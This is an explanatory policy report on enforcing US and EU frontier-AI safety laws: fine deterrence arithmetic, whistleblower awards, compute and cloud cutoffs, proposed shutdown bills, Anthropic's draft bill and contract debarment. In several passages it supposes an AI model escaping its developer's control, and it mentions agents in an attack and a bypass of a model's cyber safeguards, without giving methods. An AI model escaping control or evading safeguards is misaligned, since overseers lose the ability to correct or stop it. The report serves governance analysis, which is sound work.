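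Money can also damage a whistleblower's credibility, because a company's lawyers will ask a jury whether she would have made the same accusation for free. She could avoid the question by declining or donating an award. According to the Jamaica Observer's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026), Jacob Coxon told the New York City Council in October 2026 that AI companies were being "extremely reckless". He later pledged to donate his equity, but most employees could not afford to do the same after losing their jobs.

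## How large a fine must be to deter

SB 53's maximum fine is too small to fund an award that would tempt many safety staff to report. Whether it deters a developer from breaking the law depends on how much the developer would gain and how likely the developer is to have to pay the fine.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose the engineer's manager skips the independent check that the company's framework promises, so that the company can release its new model a month early. If nobody finds out, the company keeps whatever the extra month was worth. The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) that offenders weigh such a choice as they would any other gamble. A fine deters a company that thinks this way if

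p × F ≥ G

where G is its gain from the violation, F is the fine, and p is the chance that the authorities detect the violation and collect. The fine must therefore be at least G divided by p. If a violation is worth $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of punishment, the fine must be at least $50 million.

*The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, 2000) bases the fine on harm. In the simplest case, the fine equals the harm divided by p, so a company breaks the rule only if it gains more than everyone else loses. For a form filed late, this gives a smaller fine than Becker's condition. For a skipped safety check, it could give a far larger one, because most of the people at risk from an escaped model are outside the company.

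Insiders matter because they raise p. Let r be the chance that an employee reports the violation, w the chance that the state then collects a fine, and o the chance that it collects without any report. Then

p = r × w + (1 − r) × o

Suppose the chance of being fined is 40% if an employee reports the violation (w) and 2% if nobody does (o). These figures are invented, but o should be small because a skipped internal check is hard to see from outside. If no employee would ever report, the fine must be 50 times the gain to deter. If there is an even chance that someone will report, the overall chance of a fine (p) rises to 21%, and a fine of about five times the gain is enough. Raising the chance of a report from zero to one half therefore deters as much here as increasing the fine about tenfold.

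More enforcers can also raise p. Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalty. Under the Great American AI Act, state attorneys general would have shared enforcement with the federal one. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* says this was so that Washington "isn't a single point of failure".

### What the laws allow

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine | How violations add up |
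|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No rule for breaches that last more than a day |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | No rule for breaches that last more than a day |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same as New York | First and later violations, as in New York |
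| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | $1 million per violation | Each day is a separate violation |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | $1 million per violation; $10 million for breaching an emergency order | Each day is a separate violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No count; the Commission weighs gravity and duration |

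Early versions of the California and New York laws set higher maximum fines. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, one of several changes that a California Legislature analysis attributes to "opposition concerns". New York's act originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster. Governor Kathy Hochul pressed for much lower penalties, and the New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest". Illinois copied New York's reduced amounts but also allows fines for failing to obtain the required audit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

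The total also depends on what counts as one violation. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* names four kinds:

- failing to publish or send a required document;
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- failing to report an incident;
- failing to comply with the company's own framework.

A developer that skipped a promised check and then claimed to have followed its framework would probably have committed two violations, and could be fined up to $2 million in total. Under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, the same conduct could cost $4 million if the false statement counts as a "subsequent" violation. The section doesn't specify whether a court must have ruled on the first violation before a second one counts as subsequent.

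California's Attorney General might argue that every day without the check is a new violation. The company could answer that *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, in a neighbouring chapter on labelling AI-generated content, makes each day "a discrete violation" with a $5,000 penalty. SB 53 has no such sentence, which suggests that legislators did not intend a daily fine. The Attorney General would have a better argument for counting each model the company released without the check as a separate violation.

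The number of violations counted can matter more than the cap on the fine for each one. California's consumer-protection laws cap penalties at $2,500 per violation, yet in 2022 a state appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total was so large because the company had made so many misleading communications. A developer that misled millions of users about safety might therefore face larger penalties under those older laws than under SB 53.

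Two descriptions of the fine in the draft Great American AI Act use different but compatible wording. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives "up to $1M per day", while the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of the draft, explicitly uses the second formula.

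The Forum suggests that the FRONTIER Act's limit of $1 million a day may make it weaker than the state laws, which do not clearly set such a limit for a continuing violation. A state could perhaps divide one day's conduct into several violations, but the FRONTIER Act does not prevent that either if the company broke several duties at once. For a single breach that lasts a month, the FRONTIER Act would allow a fine of $30 million, while SB 53 probably allows $1 million.

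Smaller daily fines apply to companies that fail to file basic information about their ownership and contacts. The FRONTIER Act would fine them $10,000 a day. Illinois will fine them up to $1,000 a day, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

### A company with $20 billion in turnover

Suppose the engineer's employer has annual revenue of $20 billion. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.005% of that, or about 26 minutes' revenue. The European maximum of 3% is $600 million, or about eleven days' revenue.

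We also assume that releasing the model a month early is worth $100 million in extra profit, or half a percent of this company's turnover. The figure is not an estimate for any real company.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Chance of paying at which the fine matches a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | None; the company profits even if it is certain to pay |
| New York or Illinois, one later violation | $3 million | None |
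| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | None |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 16.7% |

Even if California were certain to win, it would have to prove 100 violations and impose the maximum fine for each to cancel the gain. If the original $10 million maximum were restored, the fine for a single violation would still be smaller than the gain. If p were 20%, SB 53's maximum would deter only violations worth $200,000 or less to the company, which is about five minutes of its revenue.

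The European fine is a much stronger deterrent, but 3% is the maximum, and the Commission must keep fines proportionate. A fine at a tenth of the maximum would be $60 million, too little to offset the gain even if the company were certain to pay it. The result also depends heavily on the assumed gain. A 1.7% chance of the full European fine would offset a month's lead worth $10 million, but if the lead were worth $1 billion, even a certain fine at the maximum would be too small.

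SB 53's fine may still be large enough to enforce some of the law's duties. A company saves little by publishing a transparency report late, so a modest penalty could get it to publish on time. The fine may be too small to deter a company from hiding a serious incident, because disclosure could delay a launch or a funding round.

A company sued by a state loses more than the fine, because customers may leave and the lawsuit may reveal embarrassing documents. To deter a $100 million gain when p is 20%, the fine and these other losses must total $500 million. SB 53's fine would account for $1 million of that, so the act relies almost entirely on publicity.

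### What a larger fine cannot fix

Some gains are too large or uncertain to price. If a developer believes that a month's lead would raise its chance of winning a trillion-dollar market by one percentage point, it will value that month at $10 billion. Even if the developer were sure to pay the European fine, it would lose only 6% of that gain. If it had a 20% chance of paying, the fine would have to be $50 billion to deter it, or two and a half years of its turnover. The developer's belief may be wrong, but it acts on its own estimate of G, which a regulator cannot observe or easily disprove.

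The possible harm may also exceed what the company could pay. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage is a thousand times its maximum fine. Suppose that skipping the check adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that costs $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion, and with p at 20%, Polinsky and Shavell's rule gives a fine of $25 billion. If the company's assets are worth $15 billion, a $25 billion fine deters it no more than a $15 billion fine would, since either would bankrupt it.

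This second problem is worse for lawsuits over accidents than for fines on skipped precautions. Of the 1,000 companies in the example that skip the check, 999 never face a victim in court, and the other cannot pay its victims. A fine for skipping the check can be applied to all 1,000 before anyone is hurt, and it can be small enough for them to pay.

A company may also come to see a fine as the price of a permitted activity. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to charge parents who collected their children late. Late pickups at those six roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the charge. Parents had apparently felt guilty about being late until they could pay for it. This is only weak evidence about corporations, because the charge was small and fell on individuals, and corporate lawyers already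 take legal duties seriously. But a safety team would find it harder to stop a launch if the chief executive could answer that breaking the framework costs $1 million.

Higher fines for repeat violations address this only if they grow fast enough. New York's increase from $1 million to $3 million would matter little to a company with $20 billion in turnover. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a company that ignored an emergency order to suspend a model could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could face a $1 million fine and ten years in prison.

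### The case for modest fines

The argument for low fines is strongest where the duties are vague, as SB 53's framework duty is, because judges will then sometimes punish a company that obeyed the law. If e is the chance of that mistake, obeying the law no longer saves the company the whole expected fine, and the condition becomes

(p − e) × F ≥ G

If violators have a 20% chance of being fined (p) and law-abiding companies have a 5% chance of being fined by mistake (e), the fine must be almost seven times the gain to deter, compared with five times if there were no mistakes. At that error rate, a $600 million fine would cost a law-abiding company $30 million on average. Raising fines restores deterrence but increases this expected loss, so a clearer duty has the advantage of reducing the number of mistaken fines.

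Large fines would also give companies more reason to keep their frameworks vague. Suppose one developer promises four weeks of testing by outside experts and another promises "appropriate" testing. If the first cuts its testing to three weeks, it has clearly broken its framework, even though it may have tested more than its rival. Legislators could reduce this danger by setting minimum standards for frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act would.

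Flat fines also take a larger share of revenue from new entrants. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold, 40 times the share the $20 billion company would pay. The European maximum is €15 million for every provider with revenue below €500 million, so a company with €30 million in annual revenue could be fined half of it.

The FRONTIER Act's fine of $1 million a day would apply to any frontier developer that published a transparency report late, whatever its revenue. The June draft had exempted companies with revenue of $50 million or less. Few start-ups can afford enough computing to qualify as frontier developers, but one that did could owe more in a month than it earns in a year. The Act's sponsors nevertheless say that it spares smaller innovators, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Jay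 Obernolte.

Large fines can also make concealment worthwhile. Suppose the company could reduce p from 30% to 5% by keeping worrying results out of writing and letting fewer people see the logs. On average, that would save it $250,000 if the fine were $1 million and $150 million if it were $600 million. With the larger fine, the expected fine would fall to $30 million, well below the $100 million gain. The secrecy would also make the company less safe, because its own engineers would learn less from its failures.

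This objection is weaker if employees can report safely, since a company usually can't hide a result unless the people who produced it stay silent. Authorities can also reduce fines for companies that confess. SB 53 already fines a company for failing to report an incident but not for the incident itself, though an honest report may reveal that the company broke its framework.

These arguments favour fines that vary with the company and the offence over a $1 million ceiling for everyone. SB 53 tells courts to consider severity, but only within a maximum that is already small for the largest developers. In California's antitrust law, *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1* uses the same $1 million figure and also lists factors such as the number of violations and how long they lasted. A percentage ceiling with a similar list would let a court fine a start-up lightly for an honest mistake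 and still impose a large fine on a company with $20 billion in turnover.

### Fines imposed so far

No authority appears to have imposed a fine under any of these laws by early December 2026. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and California's suit against OpenAI relies on other laws. The European Commission had gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only four months earlier, and a contested investigation usually takes longer than that.

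The New York and Illinois acts have not yet taken effect, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Nobody has observed how a frontier developer responds to any of these penalties.

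## Cutting off chips and cloud computing

Cutting off a developer's chips or cloud services could stop a project that a fine would only make more expensive, because no one can train a frontier model without compute. American officials already block chip sales to some foreign companies, but they have no clear power to do the same to an American developer that breaks a safety rule. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would let them halt a model.

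### Why compute can carry a sanction

A government can hardly take data or algorithms away from anyone, because people can copy them so easily, but chips are physical goods. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues argue that compute is unusually easy to govern because officials can detect it, count it and withhold it, and because few companies supply it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest clouds. A developer still needs compute after training ends, because every answer it sells to a customer uses some.

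*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, proposes that cloud providers help regulate their largest customers. Providers would secure the models they host, keep records, verify what customers claim about their work, and withdraw service from those who break the rules.

A provider doesn't need to read a customer's data to recognise a frontier training run. It can estimate the size of the run from

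operations = chips × speed × utilisation × time

A common AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 30,000 chips would reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in a little over three months. But a cloud provider cannot tell from this estimate whether the customer skipped a safety check. The provider could carry out an authority's order to cut off a customer, but someone else would have to decide which customers should be cut off.

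### From an order to a halted training run

Suppose the engineer's warning about the test environment reaches an authority that can cut off her employer's access to computing. Ordering the chip seller to stop deliveries would not fix the problem she reported, and the company could keep using the chips it has already installed. If it has 100,000 chips, expected to have 200,000 within a year, and plans a training run that needs 10 million chip-days, the order would make the run take 100 days instead of 50.

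An order to a cloud provider works faster, because the provider can close the company's accounts and stop the machines it rents within hours. But training software regularly saves copies of the unfinished model so that a hardware failure doesn't waste months of work. If the company has a copy elsewhere, it can resume training on other machines. The authority would have to reach every provider at about the same time, or forbid the company itself to resume training.

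| Source of compute | What an order could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Stop deliveries | Installed chips keep running |
| American cloud provider | Close accounts and stop machines within hours | Customers may lose service too, and the developer can move |
| The developer's own data centre | Forbid the developer to use it | No outside supplier controls the machines |
| Foreign cloud provider | Threaten its supply of American chips | Slow, and may need a foreign government's help |

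Some of the largest developers depend least on outside suppliers. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud, and xAI built its own data centres in Memphis. Other developers rent from companies that own part of them. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A provider that cut off one of these developers could lose a customer and some of the value of its stake in the developer, so few providers would do it unless the law required it.

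If the provider closed every account, the developer's customers would also suffer. A hospital that uses one of the developer's older models could lose service over an unsafe test it had no part in. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would let the Commerce Secretary issue a narrower order that restricts only certain uses, users or channels of access. The Secretary could then halt the new model's test and leave the hospital's model running.

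### What export controls allow

The government's strongest existing power over chips comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department administers. The department can use four main tools:

- The Entity List names companies and other organisations that cannot receive specified American goods or technology without a licence.
- A denial order bars a person or company from export transactions and forbids others to supply it with controlled goods for export.
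- Licence conditions can limit who uses exported chips, where and for what.
- Civil penalties reach about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, while wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million.

A denial order did more damage to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE than an earlier settlement had. In 2017 ZTE settled charges that it had illegally shipped American equipment to Iran and North Korea. In April 2018 Commerce found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and cut it off from American suppliers, including chipmakers. Within a month, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. Commerce lifted the order in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty and put another $400 million in escrow.

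Penalties for export violations can also far exceed those in the AI safety laws. Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licences. In 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. That December, the Justice Department announced a case against a network accused of smuggling or trying to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

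But enforcement can be slow. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. An escaped model could do its damage long before such an investigation ended.

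### Using these powers on an American developer

Export controls serve national security and foreign policy. They cover goods and technology that leave the country, move between users abroad, or reach foreign nationals inside the United States. If Nvidia sells chips to an American company for a data centre in Texas, Commerce normally has no export to forbid. The Entity List could not stop the engineer's employer from buying chips at home. Commerce could damage the company's foreign business with a denial order, but normally only if the company had violated export law or was about to.

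Commerce has more power over the model itself. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes a June 2026 letter in which the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

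Anthropic turned off both models for everyone to be sure of complying with an order that might cover even its own foreign employees, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. The export restriction therefore led to a nationwide shutdown, although it did not forbid Americans to use the models or Anthropic to train new ones. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic halted access on 12 June, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

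Anthropic believed the government acted because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. It called the order disproportionate and warned that the same standard would stop nearly every new model. Homeland Security News Wire objects that a few officials made the decision in private, on evidence the public could not see.

Whether Commerce could lawfully use this power to punish a safety violation depends on the violation. If a developer left its model weights open to theft by a foreign army, the department would have a plausible security reason to restrict access. The connection to exports would be much weaker if the developer had only hidden an incident from California, and a court might conclude that Commerce was using the law as a pretext. The Anthropic episode did not settle the question, because the restrictions ended after 18 days without a published court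 ruling on them. A company that sued would have to show that Commerce had exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution, because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from most of the usual court review of agencies.

### Identifying cloud customers and smuggled chips

A foreign company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent access to one through a cloud provider. A January 2021 executive order required the Commerce Department to write rules making American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. The department proposed such a rule in January 2024, which would also require providers to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. It does not appear to have finalized the rule. Even if it did, the rule would not require a provider to investigate an American developer.

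On 16 November 2026, Commerce issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through overseas data centres. Congress may add further restrictions in the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that a revised version of one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Nvidia has separately said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

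California came closer to the scheme Heim and colleagues proposed. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model. The operators would also have needed a way to shut down the machines those customers were using. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53 contains neither duty. No American law now in force requires a cloud provider to stop a domestic customer's training run because the customer broke an AI safety rule.

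The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill that Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay people who report violations of chip export controls and protect employees from retaliation. A whistleblower could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, as in the SEC's programme. On a $300 million penalty like Seagate's, the award would be between $30 million and $90 million, so an employee who saw her company ship chips to a front company could have a strong financial reason to report it. An engineer who reported an unsafe test could not claim an award, because such a test violates no export rule.

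### Bills that would let the government stop a model

A stop order avoids some of the problems of cutting off suppliers because it applies to the developer directly, including in its own data centres. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer would get a prompt hearing at which the government would bear the burden of proof.

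The order would take effect as soon as Commerce served it on the developer. It would normally also cover modified versions of the suspended model, so the developer couldn't avoid it by slightly retraining and renaming the model. The U.S. House of Representatives text also binds anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer in the suspended activity. A cloud provider that kept a suspended training run going after receiving a copy of the order would probably be covered. This provision comes closer than any other in these bills to making compute providers enforcers.

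An employee's warning might still not lead to an order. The FRONTIER Act requires Commerce to review incident reports from developers, but lets it choose whether to review reports from the public. The Act requires a referral to the Secretary only when a licensed evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, and the evaluator must make it within 72 hours. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, only about five companies are large enough to need such an evaluator.

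The same commentary criticises the bill for dropping the whistleblower protections in the earlier discussion draft, and warns that employees who used the reporting channel could lose their jobs. The warning overstates the risk in California, where SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger to a federal authority. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does not clearly override that protection. An engineer in a state without a similar law would be at greater risk of dismissal.

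Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Developers would have to build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Without that requirement, a developer might not know how to carry out a shutdown order.

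Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a shutdown switch but leave the decision to use it with the company, so it would not help if a manager refused. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it by objecting. Anews reports that Paul feared the requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy replied that another study could delay action.

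| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who could halt a model | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed; Trahan is rewriting it | Commerce Secretary | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Homeland Security | System could cause catastrophic harm |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Proposed; unanimous consent blocked | The developer | Developer's own judgment |
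| Anthropic's draft | Private draft, leaked in October 2026 | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Proof of imminent risk |

These proposals would all cut off chips in response to present danger, not as punishment for a past violation. A developer that hid last year's escape but has since fixed its test environment might owe a fine without facing a stop order. A developer that had followed every rule could still receive a stop order if its model became dangerous enough.

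Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closer to penalizing disobedience. It would require the most advanced systems to undergo testing run by the Department of Energy and would fine companies that do not comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill has been in committee since September 2025. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a broader plan to permanently ban the development of "superintelligence", WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports.

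### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and the company confirmed that the draft was its own. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes a spokesperson as saying the bill was meant to give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". Critics concluded that the bill would make it very difficult to block a model.

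Commerce would have to get an order from a court. The podcast host Rob Wiblin explains that the Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to the federal district court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no less restrictive measure would work. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

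The draft uses SB 53's threshold of harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The engineer's logs might show how her employer's model could escape, but they would be much less likely to show when it would then cause a billion dollars in damage.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would have to decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

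That omission matters most when the possible harm is enormous. The company in the earlier example has annual revenue of $20 billion, or about $55 million a day. If a one-day halt lost it all of that and harmed nobody else, halting to prevent a $1 billion accident would be justified only if the accident had at least a 5.5% chance of happening that day. For a $5 trillion accident, a chance of about one in 90,000 would be enough. But a halt in the second case could fail a strict test of imminence, because the accident is so unlikely on any given day. Wiblin similarly doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would clearly satisfy the draft.

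The evidence reaching the court might also be poor. Evaluators would register with Commerce but would not need a licence, and developers could choose and pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. The July FRONTIER Act would not protect whistleblowers, but the draft would, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An employee could therefore supply evidence that a lenient evaluator had missed.

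Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the design in a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that courts should guard a power this large against abuse, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He compared the process to emergency orders in workplace safety. He also pointed out that the draft took its thresholds from California law, let a court stop internal use as well as public release, and left export controls in place.

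Zvi answers that a judge in a workplace case can issue a temporary order before the employer is notified. He says AI needs the same sequence because some mistakes would be irreversible. He argues that the Hugging Face attack would not have met the threshold, though Commerce could have tried to prove that the same agents were about to cause something much worse.

Anthropic had reasons to distrust the executive branch. The Pentagon had banned the company in February, and the June order had shut down its best models without a stated reason. Bullock, whose comments appear in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He accepts that someone who cares about safety might limit the shutdown power if they feared a President would abuse it against a company he disliked.

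A court can provide that protection without approving every order in advance. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce stop the model first and defend its decision soon afterwards. A wrongly accused company would lose some days of business, but Anthropic's sequence would leave a dangerous model running during the court proceedings. Neither bill deals with a Secretary who refuses to act. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the Washington court too, which would preserve judicial review while preventing the Secretary from blocking action alone.

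The draft might also have taken away a power states already have. It lists state orders suspending a model over imminent catastrophic risk among the measures federal law would displace. Hashim treats that list as a ban on such orders, but Wiblin notes that the leaked text never connects the list to the clause that overrides state law. Under the text as written, states would keep the power, though the drafters probably intended to remove it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic called its wording on state law "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Cimino's statement mentioned a state role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model, but did not promise that states could order a suspension themselves.

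States are already asking courts for such orders under existing law. In October 2026, according to Zvi, eight states suing OpenAI sought an injunction against further testing of its advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards. They also asked the court to bar it from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, until it could ensure those models would be aligned with human values. Such an injunction would cover the company's own data centres as well as the machines it rents.

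## Losing government contracts

Governments have few ways to halt an AI model, but they can stop buying from the company that made it. Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and its main competitors also sell to federal agencies. A company that breaks federal contracting rules can lose this business for years, though those rules concern fraud much more than safety.

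### How debarment works

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing, lets agencies exclude a company in two ways. Suspension is a temporary exclusion during an investigation or court case. It requires "adequate evidence" of wrongdoing and normally ends after 12 months unless the government starts legal proceedings. Debarment usually lasts no more than three years. An official may debar a company for:

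- a conviction or civil judgment for fraud, bribery, false statements or another offence that shows a lack of business integrity;
- a serious breach of a government contract, such as a wilful failure to do what it requires;
- a senior manager's knowing failure to tell the government about credible evidence of false claims or certain crimes, such as fraud and bribery, connected with a contract;
- any other cause serious enough to affect the company's "present responsibility".

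Present responsibility means that the government can trust the company now. Under the regulation, officials may exclude a company only to protect the government, not to punish it. A company that lied two years ago may keep its contracts if it has since confessed, replaced the managers involved and fixed its controls, while one that committed a smaller offence but is still hiding the records may lose them.

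An official who proposes to debar a company must give it notice of the reasons and 30 days to reply. If the two sides dispute important facts that no court has settled, the company can usually call witnesses. But it cannot win new contracts anywhere in the executive branch while it waits for a decision, because a proposal to debar takes effect as soon as notice is given. Existing contracts may continue, and an agency head can make an exception for a compelling reason.

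Many companies end or avoid a ban by signing an administrative agreement, in which they promise reforms and accept outside monitoring. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP in November 2012 over its conduct in the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 workers. The agency lifted the ban in March 2014, after BP agreed to five years of safety, ethics and governance conditions checked by an independent auditor. An AI developer could sign a similar agreement covering its test environments and incident reports.

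### Whether a safety violation would be a ground

AI safety is not listed among the grounds, so whether a developer could lose government contracts depends on how it broke SB 53. A late transparency report would almost certainly not be enough. If California won a civil judgment against a developer for lying about catastrophic risk, a federal official could plausibly treat it as a judgment for making false statements.

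Concealing an incident from California is a harder case. The FAR's disclosure rule covers crimes such as fraud and bribery, but not a model's escape. The official would have to use the last ground and argue that a company that hides a loss of control from one government may hide the next one from another. The company could reply that it has since fixed the problem, which would be a good answer under a test of present responsibility.

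A contract clause would make the case much easier. It could read: "The contractor shall comply with its published frontier AI framework and with every law that requires it to report AI safety incidents, and shall send the contracting officer a copy of each report within 72 hours." A wilful breach would then fall under the second ground, and the agency could act without waiting for California to sue. The clause should expressly cover all of the company's models. Otherwise the company could argue that an unsafe test of an unreleased model had nothing to do with the older model the agency was buying.

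### What AI contracts require now

Current federal contract terms do not require AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-22, tells civilian and military agencies to protect government data, avoid dependence on a single vendor and keep the ability to monitor the AI they buy. A second memorandum, from December 2025, tells them to require language models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Vendors must also pass security reviews before they handle sensitive data.

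The Pentagon's main contract term for AI limits which uses a developer may forbid. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a similar term in March.

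Congress is considering two narrower additions, neither of which is law. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate version of the annual defence bill would stop contractors from training commercial models on government data. A separate Senate bill, mentioned in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, covers incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers and is closer to the clause suggested above.

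California's 2024 purchasing guidelines require vendors to disclose generative AI and state agencies to assess its risks before they buy it. In March 2026 Governor Newsom ordered officials to propose certifications in which AI vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations, but the list does not include catastrophic risk. A state that already requires frameworks by law could make compliance with them a contract term with little new drafting.

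### When a broken safety promise becomes a false claim

The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 per claim, from anyone who knowingly submits a false request for payment. Suppose the engineer's employer sells a model to a federal agency under a contract containing the suggested clause. Her manager skips the independent check that the company promised in its framework, and the company sends its monthly invoice without disclosing that the check was skipped.

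An invoice can be false even if the price is correct. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a request for payment can mislead by describing what the company supplied while hiding that it broke an important requirement. The government would have to prove that the company knew about the breach or recklessly ignored it, and that the breach was material to the decision to pay. The Court called the materiality test demanding. If an agency keeps paying after it learns that a developer skipped a required safety check, that is strong evidence that the check wasn't material. An agency that never enforces its safety terms will therefore weaken later lawsuits over them.

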